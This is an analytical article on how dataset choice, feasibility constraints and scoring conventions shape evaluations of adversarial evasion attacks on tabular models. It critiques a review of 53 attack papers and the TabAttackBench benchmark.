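# Choosing datasets for evaluating adversarial attacks on tabular models

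## What a dataset contributes to a test of adversarial robustness

A tabular model is a machine-learning model that predicts from the rows of a table whose named columns each hold either a number or one of a fixed set of categories. The model learns from past rows with known outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, and then sorts new rows into classes. Lenders use tabular models to score loan applications, payment companies to flag fraud, and network operators to detect malicious traffic.

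Some of the people who supply those new rows want the model to get them wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model misclassify it. An evasion attack is a method for producing such inputs against an already trained model. Much of the research concerns images, where pixel changes too faint for a person to see can make a model mistake one object for another. Tabular models have a similar weakness. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 attack papers and the 61 datasets they used, gives the example of a fraud detector that might catch a payment of 100 euros but pass the same payment at 101.

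Researchers can rarely run such attacks on a bank's live system, so they usually train a model on part of a research dataset, attack rows from the rest and report how often the attack worked. The dataset therefore stands in for the bank, its customers and its fraudsters.

### The attack as a search problem

Write x for a row, y for its correct class, h(x) for the class the model predicts and δ for the attacker's change. In the formulation of Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, slightly simplified, the attacker looks for a δ such that

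h(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω.

The first condition is that the prediction must be wrong. The second caps the size of the change at ε, the perturbation budget. The subscript p sets how size is measured. L2 is straight-line distance, L∞ is the largest change in any single column, and L0 is the number of columns changed. The third condition is that the altered row must satisfy Ω, the set of feasibility constraints, which are the rules a row must obey to be possible. Without it, the formula describes the standard attack on images. An attack is only a search procedure, so when it finds nothing, the row may still be vulnerable to a better search.

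Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the constraints into three kinds, and a loan application has all of them.

Mutability constraints name the columns that the attacker cannot change. An applicant can misstate an income but cannot alter a date of birth that the lender checks against a passport. Structural constraints keep each column within its own type and range: age is a whole number between 0 and 120, and home ownership takes exactly one of the listed values. Inter-feature dependencies tie columns together. Total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and a lender may cap the loan at some share of income. (*Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts four kinds, because it separates types from ranges.)

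Dependencies are harder to enforce than mutability or structure. An attack can respect mutability by masking the frozen columns, and structure by clipping and rounding. To enforce a dependency, it can subtract a penalty from the quantity it maximises. The penalty is zero when the rule holds and grows as the row moves away from it. For the debt rule, the penalty could be the gap between the stated total and the sum of the parts. Alternatively, the attack can repair the row after each step by overwriting the total with the correct sum.

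Attacks designed for images do none of this. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found that DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses a model's decision boundary, changed people's race and sex in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Three other image attacks did not change those columns, but only because they could not alter categorical columns under the encoding used.

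### Why a small distance can be a large change

Every pixel in an image is the same kind of quantity on the same scale, so a small total change usually leaves a picture that looks the same to a person. The budget ε is therefore a rough measure of whether people would notice a change to an image, but it doesn't work that way for a table. Changing employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters one column, the smallest possible change under L0, yet it may turn a good loan into a bad one. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) ask whether it is imperceptible to change a transaction from 200 dollars to 201, or to switch the device from an Android phone to an iPhone. Neither question has a clear answer, and they propose limiting what the change costs the attacker instead.

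The meaning of a given ε also depends on the dataset. Researchers commonly rescale each numerical column to run from 0 to 1, so ε becomes a fraction of that column's range. In a set of about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, the median annual income is 64,000 dollars and the largest is about 8.7 million. If income is rescaled by its full range, an ε of 0.1 lets an applicant add about 870,000 dollars to a declared income. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses these loans but filters out implausible values before rescaling. This kind of data cleaning can determine how large a change an attacker can make.

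A distance budget can also be too strict for categorical features. Models usually receive a category in one-hot encoding, as a group of columns in which exactly one holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. Switching category changes two entries by 1 each, an L2 distance of about 1.41. If the encoding is left unscaled, an L2 budget of 0.5 therefore rules out every change of category, including any that a real attacker could easily make.

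Researchers still disagree about whether the altered row must keep its true class. The usual definition requires it, since otherwise the model's new answer might be right. Kireev and colleagues reject this requirement for tables, arguing that the threat is real if the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible row and within budget. That seems correct for fraud, where a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever device the thief uses. It is less convincing for credit, where an applicant who actually pays off a card has become a better risk.

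### Who attacks, and what they can touch

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer; with only two classes, the two are equivalent. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, they can only submit rows and see the model's outputs, which is closer to the position of most loan applicants.

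Tables add a complication, because the attacker often supplies only part of the row. For example, a loan applicant fills in a form, and the lender then computes further columns that the applicant never sees. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) includes this complication in its benchmark. In its setting, the system quarantines any row that breaks a known relation between columns and returns a rejection.

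Each row also represents a real object, such as a program, a document or network traffic. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of such objects the problem space, and the set of number lists that models read the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a row x = φ(z). An attack in feature space edits x directly. To use the result, the attacker needs an object z′ whose row is the edited one, but φ usually cannot be inverted to find it, and no such object may exist. An attack on the object itself must meet four further conditions: the attacker must be able to make the necessary changes, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human inspector, and the changes must survive any preprocessing, such as a tool that strips unused code from a program.

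Feasibility constraints are meant to represent the problem space in the table, but they do so only to the extent that they are complete. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition, under which every row that satisfies the constraints Ω can occur in reality if Ω captures all the constraints of the domain. Nobody can check from the table alone whether Ω is complete.

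### Keeping score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered rows that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked rows that the model misclassifies. Measured over the same rows, robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100%. But papers differ on whether to include rows that the model misclassified before the attack. Including them counts the model's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attack. An attack that changed nothing would then have a 20% success rate against a model with 80% clean accuracy, instead of the 0% it would have if only rows the model originally classified correctly were included.

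Papers also differ in how they score altered rows that break a constraint, which can change the robust accuracy reported for the same model, attack and dataset. Suppose an attack alters 100 correctly classified rows and 60 of them then fool the model. Of those 60, 45 break a constraint, as do 5 of the 40 that fail to fool it. Counting every flipped prediction gives a robust accuracy of 40%. Simonetto and colleagues treat an invalid row as a failed attack, which would give 85%. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports accuracy only on the rows that satisfy the constraints, which would give 35 out of 50, or 70%.

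### What is settled before the attack runs

The choice of data determines which model is attacked. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, trained a classifier on GeNIS, a network intrusion dataset, and reached 99.74% accuracy from four columns, two numerical and two categorical. They had dropped the column that ranked as most important, a count of connections sharing a service and source address, because a model relying on it would generalise poorly to new machines. An attacker of that model can alter those four columns, and a different selection would have produced a different decision boundary. Very high clean accuracy can also indicate that the classes are easy to tell apart. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this about its two network datasets, on which all three tested models did very well, and calls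 for harder and more varied tasks.

The number of rows available to attack is often much smaller than the dataset. Many researchers attack only rows from the class that a real adversary would want to disguise, and only those the model classifies correctly. In the botnet data used by Simonetto and colleagues, 0.74% of the rows are botnet traffic. A test set of about 55,000 rows therefore contains about 400 botnet rows, and fewer are left to attack after excluding those the model already misclassifies.

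A person can write a constraint, such as total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt, only if the dataset's documentation names and defines the columns. Without that documentation, software can look for rules that hold throughout the data, as the attack in *CaFA* (2025) does, but a rule found this way may hold only by chance in that sample.

Finally, the data must suggest a plausible attacker. Phishing and credit datasets both do, but with credit data researchers still have to decide what the applicant can change, and their choices differ. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the applicant alter six Lending Club columns: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, revolving credit utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. The benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, also built on Lending Club loans, freezes the 19 columns under the lender's control. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*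 lets the attacker change every column and lists this among its limitations.

### One loan row, attacked with and without the rules

A hypothetical lender's model uses four rescaled columns: years of credit history (divided by 20), income (by 100,000), card debt (by 50,000) and total debt (by 250,000). The score is history + 2 × income − card debt − 3 × total debt, and the model approves applications that score above zero. Each row also records mortgage debt, which affects the score only as part of total debt. One applicant who would default scores −0.25, so the model correctly rejects the application. The attack budget allows each rescaled column to change by at most 0.05.

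| Version of the row | History | Income | Mortgage debt | Card debt | Total debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 years | €40,000 | €90,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 | −0.25 | Reject |
| No constraints | 8 years | €45,000 | €90,000 | €7,500 | €87,500 | +0.10 | Approve |
| History and mortgage fixed | 7 years | €45,000 | €90,000 | €7,500 | €87,500 | +0.05 | Approve |
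| All constraints | 7 years | €45,000 | €90,000 | €7,500 | €97,500 | −0.07 | Reject |

An attack that ignores the constraints changes every column in the applicant's favor and easily succeeds. But the applicant cannot add a year to a record held by a credit bureau. Holding the credit history and the mortgage fixed does not stop the attack, because the row can still report a total debt €10,000 lower than the sum of its parts. Once the total has to match, the applicant can do no better than overstate income and understate card debt as far as the budget allows, and the application still fails. The score is a simple sum, so no other search could find a better row within that budget. On this row, the model's robust accuracy is 0% without the constraints and 100% with them. If the budget is doubled to 0.1, however, a row that satisfies every constraint scores +0.11 and gets the loan.

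Real loans show a milder version of the same effect. Niewzwaag and colleagues score their models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. Their models reach about 0.90 on unaltered data. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges a row in the direction that most increases the model's error, lowered this to 0.74 in a tuning run where it could change every column. When PGD had the same budget but could change only the applicant's columns, the three models stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. Even this smaller drop may overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because masking some columns doesn't keep the others consistent. PGD can still raise declared income without changing the debt-to-income ratio.

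Constraining attacks can make a model look less robust as well as more robust. Silva and colleagues attacked 1,000 rows of their network data with HopSkipJump, a black-box method that needs only the model's predicted class. It changed 81.8% of predictions without constraints and 42.9% with them. The unconstrained rows had values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When the researchers discounted rows for distance and invalidity, the 81.8% fell to 0.12%. On their 100-point robustness scale, the model then scored an average of 83 against the unconstrained attacks, which counts as "very robust". But A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2% of predictions with rows that needed no discount, and the model's worst-case score against the constrained attacks was 13, or "not robust". Impossible rows can therefore exaggerate a weakness if researchers count them, or hide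 one if researchers discard them and try no other attack. Silva and colleagues constrained only types and categories, leaving relations between columns for future work.

### Two kinds of transfer

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Researchers call this "transfer", and we call it "transfer between models". The transfer rate is the share of successful examples that also fool the second model. Transfer matters to black-box attackers because they can train their own substitute model, attack it, and submit the resulting examples to the real target.

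Transfer to practice means that a result found on a research dataset also holds for systems in use. It is separate from transfer between models, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Two models trained on the same loans can learn the same quirk of those loans, and an attack that exploits it will transfer easily from one model to the other. The attack may still fail at a lender whose records lack the quirk, or whose software adds up the debts.

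Dyrmishi and colleagues judge a dataset by its suitability, meaning how faithfully it represents real conditions and whether researchers have good reason to use it for the attack they are testing. Suitable datasets are varied, come from fields where the model would really be used, and support a clear threat model. Results are less relevant when researchers rely on too few datasets, or on ones that are overly simple, artificial or narrow. Dyrmishi and colleagues also expect researchers to explain their choice and admit its limits, so that readers can judge whether an attack works in general or has merely been fitted to its benchmark.

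## Fifty-three attack papers and the 61 datasets they used

By that standard, Dyrmishi and colleagues judged that 30 of the 53 papers they reviewed had considered whether their datasets were suitable. Two more acknowledged the issue without acting on it, and the rest did neither. To the reviewers' knowledge, this is the first systematic review of attacks on tabular models, so its figures are a natural starting point for claims about the field's data. Several of the figures are wrong. The main findings still hold, but the count of 30 is less meaningful than it seems.

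### How the reviewers found and marked the papers

In February and March 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases for papers containing the phrase "tabular data" and either "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", and found 853 after removing duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left 40. Four of these were behind paywalls, and 22 of the other 36 qualified. To qualify, a paper had to be in English and introduce a new attack on tabular models. The reviewers excluded papers that mainly proposed defences, reran known attacks or added random noise, as well as attacks that alter an object, such as a program file, before it becomes a row of data.

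The database search found only 22 of the 53 papers. The reviewers found the other 31 in a second round, by following citations to and from the first 22 and checking the top 100 results on Google Scholar. One likely reason the search missed so many is that security researchers often describe their data as malware or network traffic and never call it tabular. Other such papers may still be missing, and the rule about program files excludes some of the most realistic attacks by design.

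The reviewers then marked each paper on eight practical considerations. "Considered" means the researchers built the consideration into the attack or tested it. "Acknowledged" means they recognised its importance, for example by naming it as future work, but did nothing about it. "Not considered" usually means they never mentioned it.

| Consideration | What earns "considered" | Papers (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
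| Efficacy | Measuring how often the attack succeeds | 53 |
| Feasibility | Enforcing realistic constraints on the altered row | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Using well-justified or multiple datasets that fit the threat model | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Testing against at least one defence | 19 |
| Efficiency | Measuring or reducing running time or queries to the model | 18 |
| Transferability | Testing the examples on other models | 15 |
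| Plausibility | Checking that the row would look realistic | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | Checking that the row keeps its true class | 6 |

Every paper reports a success rate, and Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a new attack cannot get published without a competitive one. Most papers cover two to six of the eight considerations.

### Where the data comes from

The review's catalogue lists 61 datasets: 29 from cybersecurity, 10 from finance, 3 from healthcare and 19 from elsewhere, including online advertising, steel manufacturing and a water treatment plant. Researchers reuse the finance datasets more than the others. Those ten account for 26 of the 111 times that a paper in the catalogue used a dataset, while the 19 from elsewhere account for 22.

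The most used dataset is NSL-KDD, a 2009 revision of network data from a 1999 competition, whose flaws are well known. Eight papers used it, six used CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, and five used Lending Club loans. More than half of the 61 datasets appear in only one paper. Even papers on the same problem rarely use the same dataset. The catalogue has nine datasets of phishing websites, and no more than four papers used any one of them.

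When papers do share a dataset, they often come from the same research group. Maxime Cordy, one of the reviewers, coauthored all four papers that used the most popular phishing dataset, four of the five Lending Club papers, and three of the six CTU-13 papers. Of the three leading datasets, only NSL-KDD has spread widely, with eight papers from seven groups. Attacks by unrelated researchers are therefore seldom tested on the same dataset, so a reader cannot tell whether a higher success rate reflects a better attack or easier data.

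Twelve of the 53 papers used one dataset, 22 used two, and the other 19 used three to six. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider using too few datasets a weakness, but they accept a single dataset when the question is narrow, such as whether an attack on a fraud detector is feasible.

Most of the datasets date from 2011 to 2020, but 12 are from before 2010, including the iris flower data, from 1936. Age matters less for iris measurements than for data on phishing sites and malware, which change constantly, partly in response to the models that detect them. An old intrusion dataset can therefore misrepresent both attackers and the normal traffic they try to hide in.

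### Iris, wine and the case for simple data

With phishing or fraud data, researchers can work out which wrong prediction an attacker wants and which columns the attacker controls. Iris contains four measurements of each flower, which a model uses to predict the species, and Wine contains chemical measurements of wines. Nobody gains by passing off one species of iris as another, and there is no sensible way to decide which measurements an attacker could change, or by how much. A success rate on Iris therefore measures little beyond how close the flowers are to the model's decision boundary.

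Dyrmishi and colleagues still consider such data useful for controlled experiments and illustrations. The best argument for it is that researchers can check whether an attack missed a smaller change that would have worked. Iris has four columns, so they can search the surroundings of a row almost exhaustively. They cannot do this with EMBER, a Windows malware dataset with 2,381 columns. An attack that fails on iris probably has a bug, which is easier to discover there than on malware.

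Some researchers also study robustness without an attacker in mind. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack meant to help engineers test safety-critical models that predict a number instead of a class. The attack calculates how sensitive the model's output is to each input, then pushes the inputs in the direction that moves the output most. Gupta and colleagues tried it on three small public datasets and on about 3.7 million flight records, which a model uses to estimate arrival times. They also tested a defence, spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of a neural network can amplify a change in its input. The table gives results for an L2 budget of 0.1, with inputs scaled to unit variance.

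| Dataset | Rows | Rise in the model's average error under attack | Cut in the attack's effect from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 9,568 | 61% | 3% |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 23% | 86% |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 4,177 | 43% | 68% |
| Flight arrivals | 3.7 million | 127% | 23% |

On all four datasets, the attack did far more damage than random noise of the same size, which raised the average error by about 4% at most. The small datasets were therefore enough to show that the method works, but they were a poor guide to how serious the attack is. It hurt the flight model about twice as much as the worst-hit model trained on a small dataset. The defence removed nearly all of the attack's effect on wine but less than a quarter of it on flights, so an engineer with only the wine results would have greatly overestimated the defence. The researchers gave each dataset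 a different neural network, so the data may not be the only cause of these differences.

Simple datasets are reasonable for debugging an attack but bad for measuring a threat. They are also a smaller part of the problem than their critics imply. *The Forgotten Domain*, a summary of the review on Dyrmishi's website, says that too many studies rely on small, outdated datasets "like Iris or Wine". In the catalogue, two papers used Iris, and one of them also used Wine. Far more papers rely on NSL-KDD, which has an obvious attacker and looks like a serious choice.

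A dataset with an obvious attacker can also lose much of its realism in preparation. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), by Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, tests a defence on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants described by 20 columns. The researchers dropped the columns whose categories have no natural order and treated the remaining 12 as continuous numbers. They evaluated the defence on 155 altered applications. This test cannot show what happens when an applicant changes a value in one of the dropped columns, or whether a form would accept the altered values. For Windows malware, they used attacks that modify actual program files, so the quality of the evidence varies a great deal within the paper.

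### What the marks measure

To be rated "considered" for its data, a paper needs "well-justified or multiple datasets aligned with the threat model". This combines two separate criteria. A dataset is well justified if it fits the attacker in question, and one such dataset can be enough. Using several datasets shows whether a result holds beyond one of them, but they may all be irrelevant to that attacker.

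Using a second dataset can strongly affect how Dyrmishi and colleagues mark a paper. Of the eight papers that used NSL-KDD, they marked the four that used no other dataset "not considered" and the four that added a second one "considered". A second dataset makes a result more general, but it doesn't make NSL-KDD more realistic.

Elsewhere the number of datasets doesn't explain the marks. Ju and colleagues (2022) tested their attack on six datasets, more than any other paper in the catalogue, and got "not considered". That seems fair, since the six include iris, Wine, telescope readings and robot movements. The same mark seems harder to justify for Gressel and colleagues (2021), who tested their attack on three phishing datasets, one of malicious web addresses and one of census records. A follow-up coauthored by Gressel got "considered" after testing on one of the same phishing datasets and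 one of Android malware.

The reviewers labelled their own papers no more consistently. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* used four datasets and got "not considered". Two other papers by members of the team, each with four datasets, got the same label. MOEVA, an earlier attack from the same group, got "considered" with three of the four datasets that *Constrained Adaptive Attack* used. Its fourth dataset was Windows malware, while the later paper's was intensive-care patients. The patient data may explain the different labels, because few people have a reason to falsify such records to fool a model. However, an attack tested on loan losses, engine wear and ammonia production got "considered", although it is no clearer who would falsify that data.

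Dyrmishi and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper on denial-of-service traffic as an example of when using a single dataset may be justified, because the researchers had to create the dataset and doing so took resources. In their table, they mark that paper "not considered". They don't explain individual marks or report how often two markers agreed, but they show no sign of favouring their own work.

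The figure of 30 is therefore best read as a rough count of papers that gave some reason for choosing their data or used more than one relevant dataset. It doesn't mean that 30 papers used data resembling that of the systems they wanted to test.

### Errors in the counts

The text of the review often disagrees with the tables in its appendix. A recount from the tables gives the following.

| Quantity | In the text | From the tables |
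|---|---|---|
| Papers marked "not considered" for their data | 20 | 21 |
| Datasets that only one paper used | 32 in one place, 34 in another | 35 |
| Datasets that more than four papers used | 5 | 3 |
| Datasets from before 2010 | 12 | 13 |
| Papers that used one dataset | 12 | 17 |

The first discrepancy explains why the published counts of 30, 20 and 2 add up to 52 instead of 53. The third seems to come partly from a mix-up of names. The text includes KDD99, the original 1999 data, among the popular datasets, but the catalogue lists only one paper for it and eight for its successor, NSL-KDD.

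The text's count of papers with one dataset is probably closer to the truth than the catalogue's 17, because the catalogue has gaps. It lists one dataset for *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022), which tests its attack on four. It lists only botnet traffic for *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), which also attacks a classifier of malicious internet domains. It lists only Windows malware for Erdemir and colleagues, who also used German Credit data, Twitter spam and a collection of malicious PDF files. Correcting these three entries reduces the catalogue's count to 14.

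The catalogue lists the missing credit and Twitter datasets under Gupta and colleagues, who used neither. Their paper is next to the one that did use them in the review's other tables, so someone may have entered the datasets one row too low. The catalogue also omits the PDF files and all four datasets that Gupta and colleagues did use, so the 53 papers used at least 66 datasets, not 61.

The review's discussion states that most experiments use a single dataset, and *The Forgotten Domain* repeats the claim. This is wrong however the papers are counted, because only 12 to 17 of the 53, or roughly a quarter to a third, use a single dataset. Dyrmishi and colleagues could correctly have written that most papers use one or two.

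These mistakes don't change the overall pattern. Either 32 or 35 of the 61 datasets appear in only one paper, which is 52% or 57%, and the datasets missing from the catalogue probably push the share higher. The findings about the datasets' age and the dominance of cybersecurity don't depend on any disputed figure. Claims about a particular paper are less reliable and need to be checked against the paper itself. Dyrmishi and colleagues posted the review on 18 June 2025, while it was under consideration at *ACM Computing Surveys*, and had not posted a corrected version by January 2026.

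### Little change since the review

Later work points to the same problems. In a guide to attacks on credit card fraud detection, Lunghi (2026) finds that researchers have largely ignored this field despite its economic importance. The review's catalogue supports this, since only five of its 53 papers use card fraud records. In November 2026, Silva and colleagues still described a lack of evaluation standards for tabular models. They propose their robustness score as a remedy but demonstrate it on a single dataset. A shared scoring method will not make results comparable while every group uses different data. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues a step in the right direction but limited in scope.

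Researchers who borrow an attack also tend to reuse its datasets. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, also from November 2026, compares a neural network with kernel machines, which classify a new row by its similarity to the training rows. It uses the CaFA attack, and its three tabular datasets, Phishing, Bank Marketing and Adult, are the same ones the review lists for CaFA's original paper. Only Phishing has an obvious attacker. Bank Marketing records whether customers responded to a telephone campaign, and Adult is census data released in 1996.

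The kernel machines were more robust than the neural network on Phishing and Bank Marketing, but clearly less robust on Adult. The researchers do not yet know why. A security specialist could reasonably have excluded Adult as irrelevant, and would then have reported that kernel machines were more robust on every dataset tested.

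## Eleven general-purpose datasets: TabAttackBench

The reversal on Adult is a good argument for testing on varied data, even data that nobody would attack. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, running five attacks against four models on 11 datasets, from census records to particle collisions. The success of the same attack varied greatly between datasets. Some of that variation reflects real differences in the data. Much of the rest comes from small test sets, attack settings that suited some datasets better than others, and a lenient way of counting successes.

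### What the benchmark contains

He and colleagues required each dataset to suit classification, stay under a limit on the number of columns, and represent a real-world situation with enough variety among its rows. They also consulted a list of datasets common in research on neural networks for tables, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. The column limit can't have affected the selection much, because they lowered it from 5,000 in the preprint to 200 in the journal version without adding or dropping a dataset.

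| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Test rows | Numerical columns | Categorical columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 32,561 | 6,513 | 6 | 8 |
| Electricity | Whether the electricity price is up or down | 45,312 | 9,063 | 7 | 1 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 16,644 | 3,329 | 8 | 8 |
| Higgs | Whether a simulated collision produced a Higgs boson | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 28 | 0 |
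| house_16H | Whether homes in an area are expensive | 22,784 | 4,557 | 16 | 0 |
| jm1 | Whether a piece of software has a defect | 10,885 | 2,177 | 21 | 0 |
| BreastCancer | Whether a tumour is malignant | 569 | 114 | 30 | 0 |
| WineQuality-White | How tasters rated a white wine | 4,898 | 980 | 11 | 0 |
| WineQuality-Red | How tasters rated a red wine | 1,599 | 320 | 11 | 0 |
| phoneme | Whether a vowel is nasal or oral | 5,404 | 1,081 | 5 | 0 |
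| MiniBooNE | Which kind of neutrino a detector recorded | 130,064 | 26,013 | 50 | 0 |

The collection is less diverse than one might expect from 11 datasets. The two wine datasets are parts of one original dataset, two others come from particle physics, and eight of the 11 have no categorical columns.

All five attacks come from research on images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates which direction of change in each column would increase the model's error, then moves every column by ε in that direction. The basic iterative method (BIM) does the same in ten smaller steps. PGD also takes ten steps but starts from a random point near the row. These three attacks limit the largest change in any one column. DeepFool and C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, instead look for the smallest change in L2 distance that fools the model. C&W searches for the δ that minimises

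‖δ‖₂ + c · g(x + δ),

where g is zero once the model prefers a wrong class and otherwise grows with its preference for the right one. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model as against staying close to the original row. He and colleagues added random noise as a baseline. Every attack has full access to the model and accepts any wrong answer, and none of them freezes a column or maintains a relation between columns.

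The four models are logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of the columns; a small conventional neural network (MLP); and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FTTransformer. The benchmark has no tree-based models, which remain among the strongest on tabular data, but gradient-based attacks cannot be applied to them directly.

An altered row should also be hard to notice, so He and colleagues took four measurements: the L2 distance from the original, the share of columns changed, whether the row became an outlier given how the columns normally vary together, and the size of each change relative to the column's usual spread. They combined these in a harmonic mean, where a low score means the change is hard to notice. The harmonic mean is a poor choice because the smallest value dominates it, so one good measurement can outweigh three bad ones. A row with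 the worst possible score of 1 on three measures and 0.05 on the fourth would average 0.17, which is below the benchmark's cut-off of 0.181 and therefore counts as imperceptible. None of the four measures checks whether the row could exist.

### The case for breadth

If He and colleagues had tested logistic regression on only one dataset, C&W would have looked useless on Adult or unbeatable on Higgs. A researcher who picks two datasets, as many do, could easily reach either conclusion.

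The benchmark also provides the common basis for comparison that the literature lacks. He et al. used the same preprocessing and training settings throughout and published their code. They were not promoting an attack of their own, so they had little reason to favour datasets that suit a particular method.

A broad range of datasets also suits engineers who, like Gupta and colleagues, test robustness without an attacker in mind. A faulty sensor or a typing error can push a row across a decision boundary too, and wine measurements are as suitable as loan applications for studying such errors.

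### The same attacks on different data

The table shows the percentage of test rows that logistic regression misclassified before and after each attack, at the budgets He and colleagues used for their main comparisons.

| Dataset | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.6 | 19.6 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 20.0 |
| Electricity | 33.9 | 41.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
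| COMPAS | 33.5 | 33.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 35.5 |
| Higgs | 36.3 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| house_16H | 29.7 | 29.7 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 73.7 |
| jm1 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 95.7 | 34.4 | 19.3 |
| BreastCancer | 6.1 | 11.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 |

On Electricity, 19 of the 20 combinations of attack and model had a success rate above 98%, and the other reached 90%. Testing only on Electricity would therefore hide how much the choice of attack and model can matter. On Adult, for example, FGSM fooled logistic regression on essentially every row but the MLP on only 30%.

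TabAttackBench suggests that Electricity's columns or decision boundaries are especially susceptible. The attack budget may be part of the reason. One of the numerical columns is the date, and the records cover about two and a half years. After rescaling, an ε of 0.3 lets the attack move a record's date by about nine months, which no participant in an electricity market can do.

C&W did no better than noise on some datasets and was almost perfect on others. He and colleagues conclude that its performance depends heavily on the data and the model, but its failures don't show that the rows were safe. On jm1, FGSM found altered rows that fooled logistic regression 95.7% of the time, at an average L2 distance of 0.69. C&W, which is supposed to find the nearest such row, found none beyond those the model already got wrong. He and colleagues gave C&W ten optimisation steps for each value of c,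 starting from c = 0.001, which is a short search for a method that works by gradual improvement.

BIM had a similar problem. Against FTTransformer, its success rate fell as the budget grew, from about 35% to almost zero on BreastCancer and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a competent search should never do worse with it. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues made the steps smaller and doubled their number to 20. Testing on several datasets helped, because a single one might not have exposed the fault. But when the attack settings are the same for every dataset, some differences between datasets reflect how well those settings suit each one.

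### Categories the attacks could not change

On Adult and COMPAS, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W left at least 99% of the one-hot entries unchanged when attacking the three neural networks. He et al. attribute this to the extra distance that one-hot encoding adds to any change of category. That may explain the results for DeepFool and C&W, which are designed to keep the distance small, but it can't explain those for FGSM, which moves every column that affects the model's error by the same amount, regardless of the total distance. More likely, the networks passed no gradient back through their categorical inputs, so the attacks couldn't determine which way to move them. Against logistic regression, FGSM, BIM and PGD changed 40% to 52% of the one-hot entries.

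PGD was the only attack that consistently changed categorical entries in all four models, about half of them each time. It begins with a random start that nudges every entry up or down. Most one-hot entries are 0, and any pushed below 0 are reset to 0, so about half end up changed. Random noise has the same effect. On Adult, PGD and noise each changed 52% of the MLP's input columns. TabAttackBench instead credits PGD's projection step, which pulls the row back inside the budget, but BIM has an equivalent step without the random start and changed almost no categorical entries.

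Under a budget of 0.3, an entry cannot go from 0 to 1, so an attack cannot fully change a category. At most, it can produce a person encoded as 70% married and 30% divorced. The benchmark is therefore of little use for studying attackers who lie about their occupation or marital status, even though Adult has more categorical columns than numerical ones.

### Who would attack a wine classifier?

A model that sorts particle collisions reads values from a detector or a simulation. An attacker would have to break into the experiment's computers to alter those values, and could then change the physicists' results directly. The attacker would also have no clear reason to want a neutrino misclassified.

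Wine is a slightly better case. A producer who wants a higher rating could falsify a laboratory report on acidity or alcohol. But the benchmark also counts an attack as a success when it makes a good wine look bad, which the producer would not want. If the producer changed the wine instead of the report, the tasters might rate it differently too, and the model's new answer could be correct.

The benchmark was not designed with an attacker in mind. This is clearest in an example from the German Credit data that He and colleagues use to introduce the subject. The attack changes an applicant's age from 64 to 58.6, raises the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and extends it from 24 months to 31.3, which changes the prediction from "no default" to "default". No applicant would falsify their age and nearly double the loan to be turned down, though He and colleagues call these changes minor and realistic.

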